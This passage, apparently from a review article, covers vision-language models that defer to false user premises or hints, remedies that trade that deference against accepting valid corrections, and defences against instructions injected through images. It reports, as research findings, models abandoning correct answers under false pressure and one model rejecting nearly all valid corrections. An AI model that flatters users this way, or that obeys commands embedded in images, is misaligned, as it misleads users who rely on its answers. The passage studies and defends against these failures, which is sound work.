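| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% | 44.6% → 41.2% |
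| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% | 94.8% → 83.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% | 94.0% → 82.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% | 99.2% → 95.8% |

MACI helped every model on both benchmarks, which supports the claim that these heads contribute to the errors. But on the second benchmark the average improvement was only 7.9 points, and three of the five models still followed the false premise more than 80% of the time. The second benchmark also tests a similar error, in which the text names an object that isn't in the picture.

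With MACI, InternVL3 lost 4.7 points of accuracy on neutral questions and LLaVA lost 6.5, possibly because the classifier raised false alarms or because the suppressed attention heads also help answer these questions. A language model that graded overall answer quality gave four of the five models slightly lower marks with MACI than without it, so avoiding the false premise did not always produce a better answer.

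The classifier detects that the text and picture disagree, but it doesn't determine which is wrong. If a user correctly pointed out an object the model had overlooked, MACI might suppress the heads that would let the model accept the correction. Jiang and colleagues did not test such corrections, and they leave misleading images to future work. Outsiders also can't apply the method to closed models.

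### When the user is right

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, measured how remedies affect valid corrections. Their benchmark, MM-SY, has 1,500 simple questions about photographs. After the model answers, the user asks it to switch to another option. If the first answer was right, the user proposes a wrong one, and if it was wrong, the user proposes the right one. The researchers tried several remedies on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023:

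| Remedy | Accepts a false challenge | Accepts a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Prompt encouraging confidence | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| More attention to the picture in later layers | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.4% | 42.1% |
| Preference training | 5.4% | 1.7% |

Increasing the model's attention to the picture, a test of the view that models give words too much weight, reduced its agreement with both good and bad corrections by about 30 points. The model became less responsive to the user but no better at telling the two apart. Only fine-tuning produced a substantial difference between how often the model accepted good corrections and how often it accepted bad ones. After preference training, the model rejected more than 98% of valid corrections, even though the training data for both methods included valid corrections for it to accept.

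Which version is best depends on how often users are right. Let c be the share of challenges that are valid corrections, A the share of those that the model accepts, and F the share of false challenges that it accepts. Then:

- accuracy after a challenge = c × A + (1 − c) × (1 − F)

Based on the figures in the table, the preference-trained model is the most accurate if fewer than about 33% of challenges are valid. The fine-tuned model is best between 33% and 55%, and the original model is best above that, even though it accepts almost every challenge. As in the reliability calculation for notes, a benchmark containing only invalid challenges would always favour the model that changes its answers least often.

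These results come from one old model, and Li, Ji and colleagues did not test whether the remedies work on other kinds of question. *PENDULUM* gives a reason to think that the loss of valid corrections isn't inevitable. In this benchmark of 2,003 questions, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) gave five models each question with no hint, a true hint and a false hint. They report changes as shares of all questions. Dividing these by the share that each model originally got wrong or right gives rates that we can compare:

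| Model | Wrong answers corrected by a true hint | Right answers lost to a false hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 11% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 49% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 29% | 25% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 46% | 48% |

GPT-5 accepted true hints almost as often as Janus-Pro did, but false hints made it abandon right answers about a seventh as often. This suggests that a model can resist false hints without rejecting valid corrections. The rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and some answers might have changed on a second run without any hint. *PENDULUM* doesn't test a remedy, so it can't show how GPT-5 acquired this ability.

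In medicine, reducing deference may also conflict with other aims. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 questions about medical images. When a model answered correctly, they told it that a senior radiologist disagreed, that five radiologists had unanimously reached another conclusion, or that current guidelines favoured another answer. They counted a model as resistant only if it kept its answer all three times.

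Qwen3-VL had the best score on the measure of hallucination, the tendency to describe things that aren't in the image, but it never resisted all three challenges. IDEFICS2 resisted most often on one of the three datasets, at 30.3%, but had a considerably worse hallucination score. This pattern across six models doesn't show that reducing one fault in a given model would increase the other. The hallucination score is also indirect, since it measures how uncertain a model's wording is when the image is blurred and doesn't check the answers for errors.

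All the challenges in that study were false, so it doesn't measure how often a model rejects valid corrections. A model that never gave way would make that mistake in a clinic, where five radiologists who agree are usually more reliable than a small model.

### Defences against injected instructions

Rejecting a user's correction can do serious harm, but ignoring a command printed in a stranger's photograph usually doesn't. Model developers can therefore train a model to rank sources of instructions. They write examples in which instructions from the application's developer, the user and an outside document conflict, and reward the model for following the highest-ranked source. The model should then treat a command on a web page as information about the page, not as an instruction to follow.

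Training models to resist injected commands can work very well in tests, as with the method in *Know Thy Enemy*, but models may learn only the surface features of attacks. Ranking instructions by their source also depends on knowing who wrote each one, which is harder to tell in a picture. A photograph of a whiteboard may contain the user's handwriting beside a stranger's, and the model receives both in the user's turn.

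Marking where content came from addresses part of this problem. Software can mark every part of a text document as outside material by putting delimiters around it or inserting a special character between its words. It can also label a whole photograph as outside material, but it can't easily label each word that appears in the photograph. A label also doesn't show whether the content is true.

Limiting what the system can do gives a firmer guarantee because ordinary software enforces the limits. After an assistant reads an outside page, the software can stop it from sending email or require the user's approval first. In a stricter design, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material and returns a value, such as a date. The software passes this value along without letting the planner read it, so a command in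 the material can't add a step to the plan. The drawback is that the system is less flexible and can no longer handle a request such as "do what this email asks" in the ordinary way.

This kind of limit doesn't correct a false answer, such as a report of a healthy organ in Clusmann and colleagues' cancer study. The system is allowed to reply, and the software couldn't block only the wrong replies without a correct reading of the scan. In the stricter design, the second model would return "healthy" and the software would deliver that answer as intended.

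Correcting the answer requires other evidence, such as a second reading of the scan with the printed text masked. DEAR could in principle provide this evidence, but Zhu, Xu and colleagues did not test it on injected instructions. Its checker detects conflicting accounts of a fact, so it may miss a command to leave something out of the answer, which need not state any fact.
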